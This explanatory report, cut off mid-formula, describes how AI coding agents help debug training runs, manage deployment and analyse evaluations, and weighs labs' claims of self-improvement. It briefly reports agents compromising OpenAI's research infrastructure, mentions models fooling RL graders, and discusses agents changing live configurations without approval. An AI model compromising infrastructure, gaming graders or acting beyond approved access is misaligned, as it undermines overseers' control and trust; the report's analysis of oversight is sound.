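# AI models used in their own development: debugging training, managing deployment and analysing evaluations

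## How a language model is trained, tested and served

A language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, using patterns in an enormous body of existing text. Developers prepare the data, keep large numbers of processors running for weeks to train the model, test it, and then run it on servers so that users can reach it. They now use language models for parts of this work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that its staff had used early versions of this programming model to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published similar accounts.

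### From raw text to a trained model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of a network acts on the next. Developers set the weights through a training run, a continuous job on many processors in which software repeatedly shows the model examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, splits development into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, combining the model with other software, deployment, and monitoring after release. According to the report, the stages often overlap, and outsiders know little about how most advanced models go through them.

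Olmo 3 is an exception. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the model's data, code, training logs and intermediate copies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage took. The larger version of the model has 32 billion weights.

The team first cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code repositories, academic PDFs and other sources. It then chose how much of each kind of data to use, which left a mix of about 6 trillion. In pretraining, the model goes through such a mix and learns to predict the next token. Olmo 3 went through 5.5 trillion tokens in 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) and another 35 days on 1,024. Those times include every restart after a crash.

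Two shorter stages followed. In the first, the team trained two copies of the model in parallel on 100 billion tokens each, with a higher share of mathematics, code and instructions. It then merged the copies and used tests to choose which version to keep. In the second, it trained the model on long documents for about one more day. After about 47 days the team had a base model, which continues a text well but makes a poor assistant.

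Post-training took about nine more days. The model first imitated worked examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards attempts that score well. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory to guide post-training, so the team found good settings by trial and error. For the worked examples, they tested four learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. These tests ran in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 GPUs, and the team then spent about half a day evaluating and merging the results. The final RL runs took roughly five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems.

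An RL step has more parts than a pretraining step. The model produces several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, for instance by running its code against tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computation. This made RL the most computationally intensive stage in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a set of experiments on a four-GPU workstation, though the experiments started from models that another developer had already pretrained. For Olmo 3, pretraining still took most of the GPU hours. Engineers can easily miss a bug in the grader, because the run may continue without crashing and train the model towards the wrong thing.

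The whole sequence lasted about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the earlier research, in which the team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. Leading companies, by contrast, pretrain on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Other published models, at least, go through the stages in the same order, including the one described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

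### Checkpoints and evaluations

At intervals during a training run, software saves the model's current weights to disk. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and its most basic use is to let developers resume training after a failure. The developers of Agaram, a Tamil-language model, had lost the final checkpoint of an earlier model when the machine shut itself down. They set up their next run, described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), so that if they lost the machine, they would lose at most a few hours of training.

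Training can also resume from a checkpoint. If the file includes the state of the optimizer (the running totals that the training algorithm carries from one adjustment to the next), a new run can continue where the old one stopped, even if different people run it. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers downloaded a checkpoint of an earlier Olmo model at step 1,907,359 and continued training it, saving new copies every 1,000 steps at first and every 200 during RL.

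A checkpoint is a working model. The run behind *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) halted at step 154,000 of a planned 240,000 and never resumed, so the researchers tested the last checkpoint. They expected it to perform worse than a finished model, because their schedule gradually reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, towards the end of training, and the run never got that far. Agaram's developers used a schedule that eases this problem, holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only in a short last phase. This lets a team take a checkpoint from the middle of the run, put it through a short final phase of its own, and have a usable model while the main run continues.

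Developers run evaluations to find out how good a checkpoint is. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, together with the software that gives the model tasks, collects its answers and scores them. Some tasks have an answer key. For open-ended tasks, developers often use a second language model, called a judge model, to grade the answers.

The resulting score needs careful interpretation because small models perform at chance level on many tests of mathematics and code, and the gap between two candidates may be no bigger than random noise. The Olmo team therefore added questions to noisy tests, removed others, and used a finer measure for its small trial models: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A lower figure means a better model, and the figure begins to fall well before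 the model starts getting answers right.

Developers evaluate a model throughout its development, typically alternating between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Before release, they also test for dangerous capabilities. Many publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and the reasons for releasing it.

### Release and serving

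A trained model is a file of weights. To turn it into a product, engineers add a harness, which is software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "scaffolding". ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around several models, including GPT-5. Serving means running the weights on GPUs so that many users can get answers at once. Engineers watch for slow replies and failures, and add GPUs when traffic rises.

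A company can also deploy a model internally, for its own staff, before any public release, as when an early version helps with development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### What a coding agent needs

A coding agent is a language model with a harness that lets it read files, run commands and receive the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the best-known examples. The harness sends the model the task and a record of the steps so far, and the model outputs an action, such as a command to search a log. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a person steps in.

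Even a capable agent starts with no information about why a particular training run crashed. To help, it needs the logs, which record errors, speed and scores over time, and the code that produced them. It usually also needs time on the computing cluster to reproduce faults and test repairs. Someone has to decide what the agent is allowed to change.

An agent can have one of three levels of access. With read access, it can inspect logs and code and report what it finds. With proposal access, it can also write a repair, edit a private copy of the code and test that copy on spare processors, but a person must approve the repair before it affects the live run or service. With change access, it can act on the live system without that approval.

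OpenAI's examples in the GPT-5.3-Codex announcement range from reading data to changing a live service. Codex only had to read data to track patterns during training and to trace the cause of low cache hit rates, a sign that servers are repeating computation whose results they should have stored. It also proposed fixes, and it changed a live service by scaling GPU clusters up and down as traffic surged. OpenAI does not say whether an engineer approved each step.

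A mistaken diagnosis may waste an engineer's afternoon, while a mistaken change to a live run can ruin days of training on thousands of processors. But the distinction between proposing and making changes depends on review, since an engineer who accepts every repair unread has in effect let the model make the changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence of "automation bias", the tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny.

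Companies can also withdraw access. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which gives each task its own isolated computing environment. It restored the service under much tighter restrictions. RL on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

### How an early version can work on a later one

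Talk of a model that helps to train itself sounds circular. The circle disappears once the checkpoints have separate names, as in this timeline with invented dates:

| Day | The training run | The early version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RL begins | Does not exist yet |
| 10 | Software saves checkpoint A, and the run continues | Engineers copy A to separate servers and connect it to a harness |
| 14 | Scores stop rising | A reads the logs, traces the fault to the grader and proposes a repair |
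| 15 | An engineer applies the repair and restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint | A's weights remain as they were on day 10 |
| 30 | Software saves checkpoint B, which the company releases | A, or a later copy, helps to run B's servers |

A and B share a product name but are different sets of weights. A helps the people who are training B and never edits its own weights.

Olmo 3 is a real example of the overlap this requires. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the team let its best RL run continue for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. During those three weeks, anyone with the right access could have used the finished model to work on the run that was producing its successor.

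In the timeline, A comes from the RL stage because a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can predict text but has had little practice at following instructions or using tools, so it would be bad at engineering work. OpenAI's phrase "early versions" could refer to a checkpoint like A or to a model from a separate, earlier run of the same project.

### Epoch AI's six phases

The stages of development describe what happens to the model, so describing the staff's daily work requires a different scheme. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposed one in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. The paper starts from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's closest entry to an AI researcher is far too vague to show which parts of the job a machine has taken over, so the three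 researchers listed more than sixty tasks of their own and grouped them into six phases. OpenAI has since used the scheme to sort its agents' work, and the middle column below follows OpenAI's summary.

| Phase | What it covers | An example from Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Letting the best RL run continue for 21 days |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning tests that are informative for small models |
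| Build | Code and datasets | Writing software to remove duplicate documents |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Restarting pretraining after a crash |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Comparing the results of four learning rates |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Publishing the paper and the training logs |

Epoch AI divides its "run" category into monitoring runs, operating hardware and keeping serving reliable. Debugging a training run belongs mainly to monitoring, which includes recovering a faulty run. Managing deployment falls under serving and hardware, but the decision whether to release the model belongs to "decide". Analysing evaluations belongs to "analyse", although watching an evaluation while it executes counts as "run". In practice, work can cross categories. For example, an agent that finds a fault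 in the training code and then rewrites the code has moved from "run" to "build".

Denain, Kwon and Ho decided against arranging the tasks by stage of training because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur in every stage. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are their own judgement, which they call "quite subjective", and Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that posts represent their writers' views and not necessarily those of the organisation.

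A high rating does not imply a high level of access. An agent might do all the fault diagnosis with read-only access, while another might be able to restart a live run but need an engineer's direction at every step. Tasks within one phase also advance at different rates. Monitoring a training run and launching one both fall under "run", but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from November, reported that agents were far more successful at monitoring than at launching.

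## What labs mean when they say a model helped to create itself

The idea of a model training itself is no longer puzzling once each checkpoint has its own name, but companies seldom name checkpoints separately in product announcements. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". How remarkable that is depends on which model did the work, and OpenAI's examples differ on this point.

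### Which model OpenAI credits

In one sentence of its announcement, OpenAI first credits "early versions" of GPT-5.3-Codex and then credits "Codex" with speeding up its own development. Codex is a product that people use through an app, a command line, a code editor or the web, and OpenAI changes the model inside it from time to time. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI distinguishes the product from the model, saying that Codex could already write and review code and can do far more with the new model, the successor to GPT-5.2-Codex.

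The detailed examples use both names:

| Work | Name OpenAI uses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Codex | During training |
| Adapting the harness | Codex | Not stated |
| Finding display bugs and the cause of low cache hit rates | Codex | After odd faults began to affect users |
| Writing classifiers to measure how much work the model did per turn | GPT-5.3-Codex | Alpha testing, a trial before release |
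| Building data pipelines for the trial's results | GPT-5.3-Codex | Alpha testing |
| Summarising those results | Codex | Alpha testing |
| Adding and removing GPUs as traffic changed | GPT-5.3-Codex | Launch |

Every task that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.3-Codex by name comes from alpha testing or the launch, when a version good enough for users already existed. The work on the training run is closest to what most people would call "creating" a model. The opening of OpenAI's announcement credits early versions of the model with debugging the run, but the detailed example names only the product, Codex, and not the model version.

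OpenAI also explains in the announcement that its team worked with earlier versions of the model to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones. So at least some of the help came from checkpoints of the same project, and "itself" must mean the whole project, since the released weights did not yet exist. But OpenAI does not say how much of the debugging the early versions did, and GPT-5.2-Codex could have done much of it.

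If the older model did most of the work, the announcement describes one finished model helping people make the next, and the debugging is evidence of the older model's skill. If a checkpoint of the new model did it, staff were relying on a model that had not yet been tested for release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, specifies that two outside testers, Apollo Research and Irregular, each examined a "near-final, representative version". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less precise in a post quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026). He wrote that the company had shipped 5.3-Codex faster "by using 5.3-Codex", and did not mention the early versions.

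### Four things the phrase can mean

A model that literally created itself would work out changes to its own weights and apply them to the network it was running on. OpenAI, MiniMax and Anthropic do not describe this. In a weak sense, every model that goes through RL contributes to its own weights, because the training algorithm calculates each adjustment from the model's attempts. But people choose the tasks and the grading, and a model that cannot write code can go through the same process.

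A more modest meaning is that a checkpoint, or an earlier finished model, helps people train a later version. It reads logs, writes code or analyses results, and people use its output when they train a different set of weights. This best describes the training work on GPT-5.3-Codex. The benefit can last, since a fault that engineers fix in the training code stays fixed for the next model.

A model can also improve the harness around it or the servers it runs on. The weights stay the same, but the system may become much more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to speed up a kernel, a small routine that runs on a chip. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The word "itself" fits fairly well here, because one fixed set of weights can write a harness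 and then run inside it. OpenAI's work on the Codex harness, caches and GPU clusters is of this kind, although better servers mostly make a model faster and more reliable, not more capable.

MiniMax's account includes both help with training and improvements to the harness. In March 2026, *Early Echoes of Self-Evolution* introduced M2.7 as "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". Staff had an internal version of M2.7 build a research harness covering data pipelines, training environments and persistent memory. They also let the model update its own memory and write dozens of "skills", reusable instructions for particular kinds of task, to help with RL experiments. Researchers set the direction, and the harness helps them produce the next generation of models.

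However, the meaning of "self" varies within MiniMax's account. In its main example of autonomous work, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving the programming performance of "a model", which MiniMax does not identify. Other passages describe the whole M2 series as evolving itself, and MiniMax also announces the self-evolution of "both the model and the organization". If the self includes the company, the claim is that MiniMax uses its products to improve its products, as many software companies do.

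The remaining meaning is that a model writes a product built on it. The clearest case is Claude Cowork, which Anthropic previewed in January 2026. Cowork lets people who do not program give Claude office work, such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet. Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the team had built "all" of Cowork with Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* says "pretty much" all of the code was built that way.

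People still had a lot to do. Felix Rieseberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told Axios that the team spent more time on product and architecture decisions than on individual lines of code. The work took about a week and a half, but the team had already built prototypes, and Claude Code provided much of the foundation, as The Decoder noted.

Claude Code wrote Cowork, not Cowork itself, so the Axios headline is wrong. Simon Smith, an executive at the marketing company Klick Health, nevertheless saw "at least somewhat of a recursive improvement loop", according to a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork*. It would be a loop only if Cowork helped make the next Claude or the next Claude Code. A tool that tidies a downloads folder might save Anthropic's researchers some time, but that is a weak connection to building either one.

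### What the same companies found in their safety tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for when a model's capabilities call for extra safeguards. In the AI self-improvement category, a model reaches the "High" level if it is equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". On the day OpenAI announced a model instrumental in creating itself, it also reported that the model's test results ruled out the High level.

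OpenAI based this on two tests. In Monorepo-Bench, the model had to reproduce changes that engineers had made to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests checked its code. It did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex. The other test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, is much closer to the launch claim. It has 20 real problems that had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, such as strange training metrics or subtle bugs. The model received the code and the records of the run and had to explain what had gone wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than its predecessor on this test.

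With only 20 problems, a slight difference could come down to a single one. The problems are also unusually hard, because OpenAI selected those that had taken a team more than a day. A model could fail most of them and still save engineers hours on everyday faults. But the results do not explain the word "first". GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on these tests than the model before it, so something else must have been new, perhaps its speed, the harness or how much staff had come to use it. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to find out exactly why the new model had failed where the old one succeeded.

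Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. Its system card disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short of the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, because the model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule out that ability.

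Anthropic asked 16 people whether there was more than a 50% chance that better harnesses and tools could, within three months, make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this view, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. When Anthropic contacted all five, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection, which reduced the final number of yes answers to zero.

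That zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the eleven who had answered no, and any errors in their answers would have stayed in the count. It had not decided in advance what result would rule the threshold out. Elsewhere in the card, it notes that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with sufficiently powerful harnesses and tools. Even so, a majority said no without any prompting, and in Anthropic's study of its own use of Claude Code, the model failed a significant number of real research tasks that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher.

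These findings are compatible with the launch claims because a threshold covers a whole job, while a model can be "instrumental" by helping with only some of its tasks. The same 16 people's median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. A few reported that, with some guidance, it could finish a week's work in less than a day. They also complained that it missed consequences that the tests did not cover and struggled to revise its plans when new information came in. Someone who works alongside the model can catch those mistakes and still benefit from its help, but a model that replaced that person would have to work without those corrections.

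Calling GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental" in its own creation does not mean it was indispensable. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long the model would have taken to develop without AI help, or with help from GPT-5.2-Codex alone.

Two statements can be compatible and still be slanted in opposite directions. OpenAI sells Codex to programmers, so a story about a model that helped to build itself is good advertising, whereas a High rating brings extra obligations. If a model crosses Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, the company must identify the risks from models with misaligned goals and show how it has reduced them. (Anthropic decided to publish a report on sabotage risks anyway, because it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed.) Mowshowitz made a similar point about autonomy over long tasks, a separate category in OpenAI's framework. He thought OpenAI's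 substitute tests were inadequate, and its own publicity about Codex's autonomy made a High level seem plausible to him.

### Ordinary tools or the start of something else

The idea behind the dispute dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an advanced enough machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. In 2008 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described recursion as what happens when people give an AI the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. GPT-5.3-Codex did not redesign its own algorithms, but people disagree about whether its work was an early stage of the same process, which is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

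In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its code Claude writes. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, accepts in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the figures show a helpful technology, but he sees no "great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote of a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days before it published the figures, which is a reason to read them carefully but not evidence that they are wrong.

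The better argument for this view is that people remain in charge. Programmers have long used one version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, to build the next. The old version is indispensable, but people decide what the new one should do. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues similarly that engineers organise, direct and evaluate the work of coding agents, which is a long way from agents managing the whole enterprise. OpenAI's examples count as tool use by this standard, because a team or a researcher wanted something done and used Codex to do it. The scaling of GPU clusters may be an exception.

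Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the opposing case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They define full recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and write that "we are not there yet", but they think the process has begun. They argue that big new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which models are already good at. Even if people keep choosing every direction, each person can steer far more work than before, and better models then help to produce the next ones sooner.

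They also doubt that choosing research directions will remain a human speciality. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked various Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, a few months later, 64%. This selection favoured the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, they won only about 20% of the time. The test is better evidence that the models are improving than that their judgement matches a researcher's. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is confident enough in the trend to put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*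 (2026).

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes a position between these two in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He accepts that models are improving themselves in a real sense, but his definition of RSI also requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each generation improves by more than the last, and friction does not make the loop less efficient. Lambert expects a lot of friction, because agents are good at improving one measure at a time while a leading model has to do well on many at once, and because people will keep deciding who gets the computing power.

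Both Lambert and Anthropic appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up part of a job can speed up the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the whole would go only five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. If it did 95%, the whole would go twenty times faster. The disagreement is therefore largely about the work AI would not do. Favaro and Clark suppose that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. Lambert thinks that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, and that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments. Anthropic has already met one such limit, as its staff cannot review code as fast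 as Claude writes it.

The GPT-5.3-Codex announcement describes people using models as tools to build a better version of them. Taken alone, this is evidence that models contribute to the development of new models, but it does little to settle whether that feedback loop is speeding up. To show that it is, OpenAI would have to measure the help from successive models in the same way and find it growing, and the announcement contains no such comparison.

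### OpenAI's wording later in 2026

*RSI Is the New AGI* reported that, around the time of Anthropic's June article, OpenAI wrote of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in current systems. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI described its "progress toward RSI". It announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like the February claim, this is a claim about tasks, and people still define them. OpenAI added that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate essay asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

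## Monitoring and debugging a training run

Day-to-day debugging of a training run means watching graphs and finding out why one has changed. Some faults stop the run with a clear error message, but others let it continue for days while it trains a worse model.

### What engineers watch

During a run, software on every machine sends out a stream of measurements, called telemetry. Engineers mostly watch these:

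| Signal | What it measures | What a fault can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How badly the model predicts its training text | A sudden spike, or "NaN" (not a number), which means the arithmetic has broken down |
| Gradient size | How hard the latest examples push on the weights | Wild swings from step to step |
| Reward (RL only) | The grader's scores for the model's attempts | A flat line if the grader rejects good answers, or a suspiciously fast rise if the model has found a way to fool it |
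| Throughput | How many tokens the cluster gets through per second | A drop everywhere because one slow processor is holding up the rest |
| Hardware errors | Faults in chips, memory, disks and network | A server drops out and the run stops |

In most large runs the processors work in lockstep and exchange results after every step, so one broken part stops the whole cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 unexpected interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Hardware caused 78% of them, most often the GPUs' memory, and software bugs caused 7%. The job still spent at least 95% of its time training. But at 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a full restart takes up to ten minutes.

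Most of these faults can be diagnosed without a language model. Meta has a conventional program that collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the program identifies the operation that all the others are waiting for, and then the GPU delaying it. Salpekar and colleagues tested the program by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the right server 97.8% of the time and included it in a shortlist in the remaining cases, and each analysis took less than five seconds. Restarting takes far longer, so the team's main remedy was to split the cluster into groups and restart only the group with the broken part. The team estimates that this raises the share of time 100,000 GPUs spend on useful work from 44% to 80%.

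Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, is much harder to find. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training at Meta, and an estimate from Google of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. In the 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults, including silent corruption, caused only 37 of the 678 interruptions, but engineers needed several hours to several days to find each cause. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and ran diagnostic tools on it. They also wrote a test that trains on identical data several times with every calculation made repeatable, so that any difference between the results shows the server is faulty.

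RL adds faults whose symptoms appear far from their cause. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report on its models, explains that one attempt at a task may take seconds and another hours. If the training software uses whichever attempts finish first, the early batches fill up with short, easy tasks, the hard ones pile up in later batches, and the gradients swing back and forth. An engineer looking at the gradient graph might well blame the learning rate, when the real culprit is the software that decides the order of the work. (Waiting for every attempt in strict order would avoid the problem, but processors would sit idle behind the slowest one. MiniMax compromised by letting the software pick finished attempts only from the front 30% or so of the queue.)

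To find a fault like that, somebody has to connect a graph with code that another team may have written. This is a more promising job for a coding agent than dealing with the hangs that Meta's program already handles.

### From alert to repair

Suppose the loss jumps at step 40,000 of a run. Monitoring software raises an alert, and the harness passes it to an agent with the time and the name of the run. The agent reads the logs from just before the jump, the hardware reports and the latest code changes. The evidence is consistent with either a damaged batch of text at that step or a GPU error.

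The agent tests the two explanations by copying the last good checkpoint to spare processors and feeding in the same batch again. The loss will jump again if the text caused the first jump, but probably won't if a GPU in the main cluster did. In this case it does jump, and the agent finds a corrupted file in the batch and writes a filter to remove it.

The agent then needs to confirm the repair. The jump disappears with the filter on and comes back when the agent switches the filter off, so the problem had not gone away by itself.

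So far the agent has used only spare processors, and nothing it did could have harmed the run. But applying the filter means restarting the live run from an old checkpoint and losing hours of training, so this is the natural point for a person to approve or refuse. The engineer needs to see the evidence as well as the proposed repair. The agent should keep monitoring the loss afterwards, because a repair can fail hours later even if it works at first.

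Agents do best at monitoring training runs. In November, OpenAI put agents' autonomous success rate at 79% for monitoring runs and 35% for launching them.

### What the labs report

OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.3-Codex run is the best known and the least detailed. Codex debugged the run, tracked patterns, proposed fixes and analysed the quality of the model's interactions. It also built applications that let researchers see exactly how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. These applications matter because a model can develop unwanted behaviour while its loss curve looks normal.

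OpenAI describes the kinds of work Codex did, but it does not describe any fault that Codex found, or say how many fixes Codex proposed and what share of them engineers accepted. Its account therefore does not show how well Codex did the work.

Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, a switch that makes a program output extra information. Claude then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

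The search method matters a great deal in a case like this. In an invented example, an upgrade changes 64 settings, one of them crashes every job, and each test takes ten minutes. Testing the settings one at a time could take 64 tests, or nearly eleven hours. An agent could instead undo half of the changes at once. If the crashes stop, the faulty setting is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other. Repeating this narrows the candidates to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so the search takes six tests, or one hour. If 10,000 processors at $2.50 an hour stand idle during the search, the slow method costs up to about $267,000 and the fast one $25,000.

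Claude used the one-at-a-time method. This isn't necessarily a worse choice with many machines, because 64 tests run side by side also finish in ten minutes. Anthropic doesn't say how many settings there were or how many tests ran at once.

The halving method also relies on a crash that happens every time. If the bad setting crashed only one job in ten, a single clean test would prove very little, and it would take 29 in a row to bring the chance of wrongly clearing the setting below 5%. Claude had plenty of evidence in this case, because tens of thousands of jobs were failing.

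Anthropic's figure of two to three days is an estimate of engineers' work, and nobody did the same job without Claude for comparison. I would not multiply it by the price of a cluster, because engineers can often undo an upgrade and let the jobs run while they look for the cause. The time saved for the engineer may therefore be much greater than the time saved for the machines. The case is good evidence that an agent can handle this sort of fault, but Anthropic chose it to illustrate what Claude can do, so it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed.

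### What 30–50% is a percentage of

MiniMax describes how its RL team routinely uses an agent, rather than a single incident like Anthropic's. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent, which helps review the literature, keeps track of the agreed specification, prepares the data and launches the experiment. The agent then monitors the experiment as it runs. When something looks wrong, it reads logs, analyses the measurements, repairs code, files merge requests (proposals to add its changes to the shared code) and runs smoke tests (quick checks that a program starts and does roughly what it should). MiniMax says this work could previously have required several researchers from different teams.

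M2.7 is "capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow", according to the March announcement. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, published in May, is slightly more specific, describing the model as absorbing 30% to 50% of the "daily iteration workload". Neither document defines the workload or explains how it was measured.

The 30–50% figure can hardly be a share of the kinds of task, because the agent takes part in nearly every step on MiniMax's list. It might be a share of the individual tasks that come up in a day, or of the hours people used to spend. If the agent took over 30–50% of the hours and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1.4 to 2 times as much work. But if it took over 30–50% of the tasks, and those were the five-minute ones, the gain might be small.

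The percentage of work an agent handles also doesn't measure how much time it saves people. If a team keeps working 100 hours a week while an agent runs extra experiments that would have taken people another 100, the agent handles half of the workload but saves nobody any time. That may still be an excellent result if the extra experiments were worth running.

Sebastian Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, points out that the percentage is an internal measurement with too little detail for anyone to reproduce. He treats it as an example of how MiniMax uses its model, which seems right to me. The list of steps is more informative than the percentage.

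According to the technical report, researchers set the goals, steer the agent by chat and review its output, and major decisions wait for that review. Between reviews, the agent can continue "bounded analysis" alone. However, the same passage also describes M2.7 debugging code and adjusting configurations automatically, so that it "directly intervenes in its training loop", which goes beyond analysis. A person normally has to approve a merge request, but a changed configuration may take effect at once, and MiniMax does not specify which settings the agent may change without approval.

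### Choosing the next step

In debugging, deciding what to look at next is harder than reading logs and running tests, and a wrong choice can waste an afternoon. Anthropic compared models' next steps with researchers', using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 on problems such as a training run that kept crashing or a poor benchmark score.

The researchers' 129 poor choices were detours from which the session eventually recovered, and the models saw only the work from before each one. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. At the 127 moments when the researcher's step was strong, the models won about 20%.

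At a known detour, almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of looking better, particularly if the judge is given the detour's outcome but has to estimate the alternative's. Opus 4.5 roughly broke even with the researcher at 51%, which is a rather poor score given that every case was selected because the researcher had taken a detour.

Neither figure reveals how a model would do over a whole session. That depends on how common detours are. If they make up a share *d* of all the moments, and the rest are strong, a model with Mythos Preview's score would win about

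$$0.64d + 0.20(1-d)$$

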